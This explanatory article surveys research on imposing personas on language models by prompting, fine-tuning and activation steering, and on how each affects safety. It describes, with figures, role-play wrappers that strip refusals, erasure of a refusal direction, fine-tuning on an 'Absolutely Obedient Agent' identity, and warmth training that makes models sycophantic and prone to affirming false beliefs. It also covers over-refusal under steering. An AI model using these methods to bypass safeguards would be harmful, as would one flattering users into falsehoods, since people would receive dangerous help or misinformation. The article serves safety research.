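# Safety testing of language-model personas imposed by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering

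## How is a persona imposed on a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of writing. A model that does this well can continue text in very different voices, such as a pirate's speech or a solicitor's letter. In a second stage, called post-training, developers teach it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. Researchers use the word persona for a consistent character or set of traits that a model expresses across conversations. The default assistant is one of many personas that the same model can produce.

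In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped some of the other personas. They prompted three open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers fixed by training) anyone can download, to play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan. They recorded the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes afresh for every token. The activations varied most along a single line, with the assistant close to one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The researchers concluded that post-training moves a model into the assistant's region but holds it there only loosely.

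Developers often want to change a model's persona. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including game characters, customer-service agents, companion robots and tutors that show pleasure at a right answer. The companies that make the largest models also shape their own default assistants, partly to give them an engaging style. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this "character training" as a critical part of industry practice, although the companies have not published the full details.

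An online furniture shop that wants its support assistant to be warm and conscientious can describe that persona in the prompt (prompting), train the model further on examples of it (fine-tuning), or add a vector to the model's activations while it runs (activation steering). The choice of method can affect safety. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that, on one model, the same persona was among the safest when imposed by prompting and the least safe when imposed by steering.

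Most of this research describes personas with the Big Five, a psychological model that rates people on five scales: openness, conscientiousness (organised versus careless), extraversion, agreeableness (kind versus cold) and neuroticism (anxious versus calm). Applied to a language model, these labels describe the text it produces, not whether it has an inner life. The shop's assistant is high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and average on the rest. Li and colleagues tested this combination as one of 25 personas. The others included a high and a low version of each trait and several manipulative or callous characters.

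### Writing the persona into the prompt

The cheapest method is to ask. A system prompt is a block of instructions that stands before the conversation, and the developer who deploys the model usually writes it. Li and colleagues used prompts of about 50 words, which they built from adjectives that psychologists associate with each trait. The shop's version might read:

> You are a support assistant for a furniture shop. You are organised, thorough, reliable, warm, patient and kind. You check details before answering and follow up on promises. In other respects your personality is average. Express these qualities in every reply without mentioning them.

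Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. A 50-word persona prompt sits at the start of the text that the model continues, and it influences each reply just as the rest of the conversation does.

The shop can add example exchanges, which is called few-shot prompting. In one, a customer might complain about a late sofa, and the assistant apologises, looks up the order, gives a date and offers to send a message when the van leaves. Li and colleagues used five such exchanges per persona, all on harmless subjects such as daily routines. Whether examples strengthen a persona seems to depend on the model and the task. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to express emotions strongly, 77.5% of its open-ended answers showed the intended emotion with instructions alone and 87.3% with examples added. But Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive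 Activation Addition*, found examples less effective than a system prompt in early trials on an older model.

Prompts give only rough control over a persona's intensity. A developer can write "slightly" or "intensely", or specify numbers. Big5-Scaler, for example, one of the methods that *FATE-5* (2026) reviews, puts numerical Big Five scores in the prompt.

### Training the persona into the weights

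Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, here on examples of the persona. The shop would collect dialogues in which a support agent behaves as the shop wants, then train the model until similar replies become more probable. Full-weight fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. According to *LoRA* (2021), this can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold on a model the size of GPT-3.

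Few shops have thousands of suitable dialogues, so developers often have a model write them. Maiya and colleagues published a complete procedure, which starts with about ten first-person statements for each persona. The shop's list might include "I check the order number before I promise a date." A larger teacher model received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character, while the model to be trained answered the same questions without the statements. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to make the model's answers more like the teacher's and less like its original ones. Finally, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. They used LoRA throughout and applied the procedure to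 11 personas, from poetic to malicious, on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make its behaviour broadly harmful, including in ways the examples don't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

### Adding the persona to the activations

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's residual stream, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer (the design behind most current language models) keeps for each token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The steering vector is added to the same sum, and it points in a direction that corresponds to a trait.

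Panickssery and colleagues developed a widely used method for finding such a steering vector, and Li and colleagues applied it to the Big Five personality traits. They used the following steps for conscientiousness.

1. Write 200 pairs of sentences, one high in the trait and one low, matched for length, topic and structure. A pair for the shop could be "I checked the order twice before I replied" and "I replied before I looked at the order."
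2. Run each sentence through the model and record the residual stream at the last token, at every layer of interest.
3. Subtract the low recording from the high one in each pair, and average the 200 differences. Whatever the two sentences share cancels out.
4. Divide the average by its own length, so that the result has length 1. This step is the normalisation.
5. While the model generates text, add the result, multiplied by a chosen number, to the residual stream at the chosen layers.

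In symbols, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the two recordings of a pair:

d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

v = d / ‖d‖

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, ‖d‖ is the length of d, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the intervention. In their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues steered at layers 8 to 15 of the model's 32 layers, with α = 1 and a separate v for each layer.

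This example uses two dimensions to keep the arithmetic simple, although real residual streams have thousands. In two pairs of sentences, the careful sentences produce (3, 6) and (5, 4), and the careless ones both produce (1, 1). The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), and their mean is d = (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a conscientiousness vector of (0.6, 0.8). In the same example, warm and cold sentences give d = (4, −3) and an agreeableness vector of (0.8, −0.6). The model is halfway through a reply to a customer, and the residual stream at the current token is h = (2, 1).

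| Persona | Vector added to h | h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, α = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Conscientious, α = 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (3.2, 2.6) |
| Conscientious and warm, α = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | (3.4, 1.2) |
| Careless, α = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Careless and warm, α = 1 | (0.2, −1.4) | (2.2, −0.4) |

The third row shows the shop's assistant. Creating the careless personas doesn't require a second set of sentences, because negating the conscientiousness vector reverses the trait. Li and colleagues built all their low-trait personas this way.

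In the table, one trait moves h by a distance of 1, while two traits together move it by √2, or about 1.4, because the formula adds the vectors without scaling down the total. The toy vectors are perpendicular, and the real ones nearly are. The average cosine between trait vectors on Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. At the same α, steering therefore moves h roughly twice as far for a persona with five non-average traits as for a persona with one.

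Increasing the steering coefficient strengthens a persona only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that the target behaviour usually peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then faded, while the text kept losing coherence as the coefficient rose. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 that prompting reached on the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Steering can apparently make a shop's assistant warmer, but facts such as the returns policy still have to go in the prompt.

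Prompting also changes a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations on the same text with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas standard activation steering applies the same change at every steered token.

The subtraction in the recipe also works for behaviors other than personality traits. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied it to harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models. This gave them a "refusal direction" in the residual stream, associated with declining harmful requests. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests as well, and one response said that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely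 stopped the models from refusing.

Later work complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond a model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together.

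With vectors of length 1, Joad and colleagues settled on a steering coefficient of α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. The same coefficient can thus have a large effect on one model and a negligible effect on another, unless the experimenter scales it to the typical size of the model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did.

### Who can use each method, and who can see it

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
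|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Users, through their own messages; developers, through the system prompt | Customers of a fine-tuning service; holders of the weights | Holders of the weights who also run the model |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the prompt | Until someone retrains or replaces the weights | As long as the running code adds the vector |
| Where an outsider could find it | In the prompt, if the developer or host discloses it | In a comparison with the original weights | In the code that runs the model |

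A customer chatting with the furniture shop can't tell from the warm, careful replies which method produced the persona. An auditor with the system prompt and the weights file would find a prompted persona at once and could detect a fine-tuned one by comparing the weights with the original release. The auditor would miss a steered persona, because steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights file.

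Customers can fine-tune a provider's model only while the provider offers the service. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026, and will restrict new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

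People with access to open weights face no such restriction, and fine-tuning or steering a model takes little time and hardware. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples in ten minutes using two GPUs, and produced a steering vector in less than five minutes using one.

The methods overlap. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing a direction from the activations is mathematically equivalent to a particular edit of the weights, so the same change can be made while the model runs or saved in its weights. Preventative steering combines steering with fine-tuning. The developer adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that training need not store the trait in the weights.

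A developer can also combine several methods, and the combined effect is hard to predict. In a test of corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers) by Panickssery and colleagues, the probability Llama 2 13B gave to the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with a system prompt, and to 0.93 when they added a steering vector. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) reports that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors for the Big Five traits. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, fine-tuned personas were more robust than prompted or steered ones to prompts designed to break them.

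### How researchers measure safety

In the usual test, researchers impose the persona, send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and classify the replies. Li and colleagues used about 380 requests in eight areas, including medical advice, fraud, malware and violence.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method works for formulaic refusals, but it doesn't check the rest of the reply, and a model can apologise and then supply the instructions. Researchers therefore add a safety judge, which is a classifier or language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe.

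The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a reply the judge labels unsafe. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Persona studies use the term even when the request is a plain question with no attack.

Suppose the shop sends its assistant 200 harmful requests and the assistant declines 150 of them. Of the other 50 replies, the judge labels 30 unsafe and 20 safe, perhaps because those 20 are vague or change the subject. The refusal rate is 150/200 = 75%, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 30/200 = 15%. The two rates need not add up to 100%, and a heavily steered model that writes gibberish may score low on both. To detect a model that refuses everything, testers also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. If the assistant declines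 10 of 200 ordinary questions about sofas, its over-refusal rate is 5%.

These results depend on the judge. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content, and also had three people independently label 100 replies. The three agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because even people disagreed about some replies, small differences in ASR deserve caution.

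Comparing methods also requires measuring persona strength, meaning how strongly the persona shows in ordinary, harmless conversation. Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 as the judge, having it rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait and score coherence and relevance separately. If the shop's prompt makes the assistant much warmer than the default and its steering vector makes it only slightly warmer, a difference in ASR between them may be due mostly to persona strength rather than method.

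## What does a persona in the prompt do to safety?

In an early demonstration, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*) used the system prompt to give ChatGPT personas, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, and collected more than half a million replies. Toxicity rose up to sixfold, depending on the persona. Whichever persona it had, the model also disparaged some groups about three times as much as others. These results describe a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has long since replaced.

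Later work found that the effect depends on the character. Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted three models with traits from HEXACO, a six-trait personality framework similar to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. Bias, negative sentiment and toxicity all shifted with the traits, and some trait settings reduced them. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that role-playing agents face a trade-off between portraying a character well and staying safe. They traced part of this trade-off to villainous characters being paired with risky user questions.

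### Refusals with and without a persona

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared refusal rates while using language models to generate hate speech as training data for detectors. They asked for negative content about an identity group either directly or in the voice of a persona. Each condition combined 100 personas with 34 groups, which made 3,400 prompts per model.

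| Share of requests refused | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Request with a persona | 29.5% | 79.9% | 87.7% |
| Change in points | −66.7 | −20.1 | −12.3 |

All three models are older, so the table doesn't show how current ones behave. It does show that models can differ greatly, since the same prompt change removed most of GPT-4o-mini's refusals but only about an eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's.

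The persona may not cause all of the drop. The project's standard prompt also presents the task as fiction writing with an educational purpose, a framing Zhang and colleagues chose partly because it reduces refusals. A model that answers might be responding to the character, the fictional framing, or both.

The refusal counts are also rough, because the researchers searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When they built their full dataset, they used a second filter to catch replies that the keyword search had missed, such as general discussions of hate speech in place of the requested monologue. These made up another 8.6% of outputs across eight models, and 14.0% for Claude. The figures with a persona may therefore understate refusals, especially for Claude.

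In the full dataset, only 3.6% to 4.3% of the replies from these three models counted as hate speech, though half of the prompts had asked for positive views. A reply counted if at least four of six automated judges classified it as hate speech. On GPT-4o-mini, personas inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan produced hate speech 21.3% of the time, compared with 6.8% for general-purpose personas. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the 3.6% that the paper gives for the same model overall, so the direction of the difference is safer to rely on than its size.

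### Why role-play weakens refusal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found evidence against the explanation that role-play disguises a request so that the model no longer registers it as harmful. They left harmful requests in plain view but placed them inside four role-play wrappers, blocks of text that add a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. Across four open-weight models and two sets of harmful requests, average refusal rates ran from 41.0% to 99.4% without a wrapper and from 0% to 10.4% with one. For three of the models, the wrapped prompts also lacked the usual "helpful assistant" system message, so this first comparison changes two things at once.

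In a second experiment, the researchers kept the system message fixed and tested every combination of the wrappers' three components. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that received harmful help. The averages below cover three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), and the intermediate rows were calculated from the reported increases.

| Added to the harmful request | Harmful compliance |
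|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.6% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Answer instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and answer instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and answer instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The persona added only 3.7 points on its own, so testing it alone would have made it look almost harmless, but it added 31.2 points when a scenario was already present. If the effects of the three components were additive, the full wrapper would reach about 35%, less than half the actual figure.

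This matters for the furniture shop from the previous section because the shop writes only the persona, but a customer can add a scenario and instructions in the chat. The wrappers' personas came with an assignment and drew on known jailbreaks, so a warm support agent may well interact less strongly with what the customer adds. A test that sends only plain questions would not show how strong that interaction is.

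To see what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form. They averaged the activations for each kind of request and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a contrast vector, which they built in much the same way as the steering vectors described earlier. They measured it at the tokens of the request, and again at the marker tokens just before the answer begins. At each place they compared the contrast under role-play, δ, with the contrast for the plain request, r:

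score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

The dot product δ · r multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along the original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction.

Suppose r = (3, 4) both at the request and just before the answer, so ‖r‖² = 25. If role-play changes the contrast at the request to (2, 3.5), the score there is (6 + 14)/25 = 0.8. If it changes the contrast just before the answer to (1.5, −0.5), the score there is (4.5 − 2)/25 = 0.1.

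The real scores were close to these. On one of the two request sets, the researchers looked at requests that a model refused when asked plainly but stopped refusing under role-play. In the three models they could compare, the score for these requests was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. For requests that the model still refused under role-play, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. So the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests at the request, but the part of that signal associated with refusing had faded by the time the answer began.

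Some of this pattern arises because these models process text in order, so instructions that come after a request can't alter the activations at the request itself. This partly guarantees a high score there, so the gap between the two places doesn't prove that a signal failed to travel from one to the other. The difference between requests the models stopped refusing and those they still refused is more informative, since both groups had the same kind of wrapper.

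The researchers also kept the prompt unchanged and edited the activations just before the answer. At the best settings, adding back the missing contrast restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. They searched for those settings on the same requests they used to build the edit, which inflates the result. Tests on separate requests supported the causal claim for the scenario and the answer instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points when the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the output of the same heads on a prompt without the scenario.

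The causal evidence is weaker for the persona. With the full wrapper in place, reversing the persona's average effect on the activations lowered harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, but did not help in the two Qwen models. The edits also affect harmless requests. Reversing the scenario's effect raised refusals of these by 87.4 points in Gemma and 33.5 in Llama.

Role-play seems to weaken the refusal signal without reversing it. A reversed signal would have given negative scores, but the average scores just before the answer stayed slightly above zero. In the same cases, the contrast shrank to between 17% and 29% of its original length and turned partly away from its original direction.

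The models in these experiments are all transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that models with other architectures share the refusal direction. They rotated a transformer's refusal direction into the activations of a state-space model, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Removing that direction made the state-space model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Role-play may weaken refusal in such models in a similar way, but removing the direction by hand doesn't show that it does.

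### Harms that a refusal test misses

A persona can also make a model less reliable on harmless requests. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then asked for something substantial. They made two versions of each task, with opening requests that differed only in whether they included the role. Both included rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase.

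The table shows how much each score changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale. Lower scores in the second column mean more specifics, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation supports.

| Model | Following checkable rules | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | −2.5 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | −1.6 | +18.5 |
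| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.1 | +0.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | −28.9 | −0.7 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +0.9 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | −1.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | −0.8 | +1.0 |

Every model followed the rules less often, by 17 to 30 points. This is the study's firmest result, because a program did the scoring and the drop barely changed when the researchers adjusted for reply length. A reply that broke even one rule counted as a failure. Compliance fell more for rules about a reply's content than for rules about its format.

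The rise in unsupported specifics is much weaker. It was small in six models and absent in the other two, and it disappeared after adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues conclude that a persona makes replies more elaborate, and that elaborate replies leave more room for unsupported specifics. They sorted 321 such failures from the largest Qwen model by hand. Statistics made up 32.7%, and named people, products or institutions another 25.2%.

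For the furniture shop, the first result is the more worrying one. Its system prompt probably contains rules as well as a persona, such as a ban on promising refunds or a required line about assembly risks. The study tested only instructions about formatting and wording, and it put the role in the user's message, often in a phrase as short as "as a data scientist". But if a persona did make the shop's assistant ignore the refund rule, the shop wouldn't notice by checking only whether the assistant refuses requests for malware.

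### Do kind or cautious personas protect?

If a villain persona can weaken refusal, a conscientious one might strengthen it. When Li and colleagues imposed personas by prompting, the conscientious and agreeable one was among the safest, which gives this idea some support. But that ranking only compares personas with each other, so it doesn't show that this one was safer than the default assistant.

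The better evidence concerns a persona with an explicit safety role. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusals of attacks in all three safety benchmarks tested. The largest increase was from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. In one example, a user told Qwen2.5 7B to play a character without restrictions. The model complied when it had no persona but refused when it had the safety persona.

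This probably doesn't carry over to the furniture shop. A safety monitor's description is about refusing harmful requests, so the prompt is in effect an extra safety instruction. "Warm, patient and kind" contains no such instruction. A shop that wants more refusals of harmful requests would do better to ask for them directly than to rely on a pleasant persona. Even the safety monitor failed to refuse 29.1% of the JailbreakBench attacks, and a persona that refuses more attacks may also refuse more ordinary questions.

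### How long does a prompted persona last?

Most of the safety figures so far come from single replies, but a customer may send a dozen messages, and prompted personas tend to fade in longer conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result comes from LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, talking to itself, so it may not apply to newer models or to conversations with people. The review also cites newer work in which several kinds of model followed instructions less and less as conversations grew longer, and a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues in which models eventually returned to their default ways of responding.

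Kenneth Li and colleagues hypothesized that one cause is decaying attention to the system prompt. Transformers use attention to weigh earlier text when they choose the next token, and that attention is divided between the system prompt and everything that follows it. If the shop's persona takes 50 words and each round of conversation adds 300, then after eight rounds the persona is 50 words out of 2,450, or about 2% of the text. Attention doesn't simply follow word counts, so this is only a rough illustration.

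A fading persona can make a model more or less safe. A model that loses a callous persona may return to its safer default, while one that loses a safety monitor persona gives up the extra refusals. The default can also drift. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas, with no persona assigned. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing. They moved furthest from it in conversations that resembled therapy or turned to philosophy, although no one was trying to jailbreak them. Drift is therefore probably a risk for a companion character that listens to a lonely user for an hour, but not for a support assistant that discusses delivery dates.

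It can also be hard to tell whether a persona is still in force. In a long-running agent, the persona may drop out of the system-level instructions while the earlier conversation still shows it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) starts from a real failure of this kind, in which an agent appeared to resume its character normally after a user had contradicted it. Such a recovery could mean that the agent talks like the persona again or that it acts on the persona again, and the experiments separate the two.

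The side effects of a persona may outlast a single reply even when the character is fading. Ji and colleagues extended their paired tasks into conversations of three to five turns with a simulated user, and scored the whole conversation up to each point for unsupported specifics. In the four Qwen models, the scores fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and never fully recovered. Conversations with a persona always scored lower than those without one. A cumulative score is slow to recover by design, because an invented statistic in the first reply still counts in the fifth. The statistic also stays in the model's context for later replies.

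## What does fine-tuning on a persona do to refusals?

Fine-tuning puts the persona in the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a prompt that a long conversation can crowd out. But the same training can change how the model answers harmful requests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, tested this by training 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. The characters came from RoleBench, a collection of questions with in-character answers, and included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films.

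Before fine-tuning, the model refused 98.46% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful instructions. The 95 fine-tuned copies refused 74.78% on average. Their role-play score, which measures word overlap with RoleBench's reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

The average hides large differences between characters. The more villainous ones generally lost more refusals, as four of the researchers' examples show.

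| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine, a wise and compassionate ruler | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |

Zhao and colleagues also trained two other models on ten of the characters, using both full-weight fine-tuning and LoRA. The table gives average refusal rates on AdvBench.

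| Model | Before training | After full-weight fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.46% | 76.40% | 87.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.04% | 88.19% | 89.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.42% | 93.12% | 85.04% |

Qwen and Gemma lost far fewer refusals than Llama with full-weight fine-tuning, but Gemma lost the most with LoRA. The results therefore don't support calling any one model better at keeping its refusals overall, and a test of one kind of fine-tuning may not predict the results of the other. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher, which may explain part of the difference.

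A model that fails to refuse doesn't always give a harmful answer. The judge, GPT-4o, checked only whether a reply explicitly rejected the question. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, the model trained as Gaston laughed and boasted about Gaston's own drinking. That reply gives no instructions, but it also doesn't mention that bleach can kill. Jokes like this may account for some of the fall in refusals, so the attack success rate (ASR) may have risen by less than refusals fell.

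Full fine-tuning also made Llama easier to jailbreak. Its average refusal rate across five kinds of attack fell from 78.8% to 46.1%. The rates for Qwen and Gemma rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to the models becoming worse at decoding requests hidden in ciphers or computer code. An increase for that reason is hardly a safety improvement, because the models haven't recognised the requests as harmful.

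### Is it the persona or the training?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a persona. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned the models on ten handwritten examples in which the model takes on a new identity, the "Absolutely Obedient Agent". GPT-4 then rated the replies to 330 harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

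| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ten obedient-agent examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |

The ten examples contained nothing harmful, unlike the data that produces emergent misalignment. In some, the model stated its new name, and in others it promised obedience and then carried out a request, such as writing something funny about cats. The researchers kept a system prompt describing the obedient agent during the test, so the last row measures the training and the prompt together. The prompt had no effect on the untrained models, which scored 0% with it.

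Role-play training could reduce refusals in two ways. Any further training might weaken the model's tendency to refuse, or the model might learn to answer as a character who wouldn't refuse. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same questions, with answers of similar length but no persona, using the same learning rate and number of steps. If the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points in the copy without the persona and 25 in the copy with it, the persona would account for the other 15.

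Zhao and colleagues did not run this control. Their best evidence that the persona matters is the difference between characters, since any general weakening from fine-tuning should affect Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger about equally. But the training texts differ in more than character, and a kindly character might protect refusals and so hide some of the general weakening. The persona probably explains much of the difference between characters, but it is unknown how much of the average loss of refusals it explains.

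### Warm personas

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, studied the kind of warm persona the furniture shop wants and ran a control close to the one described above. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. For two of the models, they also trained a version on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style.

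On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' false beliefs, a tendency called sycophancy. One warm model, asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

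The 2026 journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. That range describes the worse cases better than the average. In the 2025 results, Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief, while GPT-4o's increases were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

The models fine-tuned to be cold were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the lost accuracy came from the warmth, not from fine-tuning in general. A warm system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. On plain questions, it lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 9.7 for warmth training. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas warmth training lowered it by 4.8.

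The warm models refused the clearly harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the original models did. One likely reason is that about a sixth of the training conversations came from a refusal category, so the models were trained to refuse warmly. Qi and colleagues found that mixing in examples of refusals reduces the damage fine-tuning does to safety, though it didn't restore the original level. Another possible reason is the learning rate, which was a tenth of the one Zhao and colleagues used for LoRA.

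Other refusals disappeared after fine-tuning. While scoring the factual tests, Ibrahim and colleagues counted the replies in which a model declined to answer, either for safety reasons or because it claimed not to know. These are the counts for Llama-70B on two of the tests.

| Questions | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 67 | 12 | 6 |

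On medical questions, the cold model declined slightly more often than the original and the warm model almost never declined, which suggests that warmth reduced refusals. Both trained models declined far less often than the original on disinformation, which suggests that the training itself was the cause there. The counts come from a keyword search, so they may miss refusals that a warm model words differently, but they suggest that a model trained on a persona can keep its AdvBench score while becoming much more likely to answer questions that the original handled cautiously.

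The AdvBench result may not extend to jailbreaks either. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks. AdvBench consists of plain requests, so both findings could be true. Cheung and Yang examine whether the cause is warmth itself or the way researchers build the training data. In their alternative data, disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, so the model is trained on warmth without an agreeable user.

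The sycophancy result is probably more pressing for the shop. Few customers will ask a furniture assistant for malware, but some will insist that a tall bookcase doesn't need fixing to the wall, and an assistant trained to be warm may be more likely to agree with them.

The character training of Maiya and colleagues, described earlier, made personas harder to dislodge than prompting or steering did. This robustness helps if the persona is caring, but it also makes a malicious persona harder for a user or a later developer to correct.

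### Keeping refusals during role-play training

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It looks for training examples that might weaken refusals and limits how much the model can change when trained on them.

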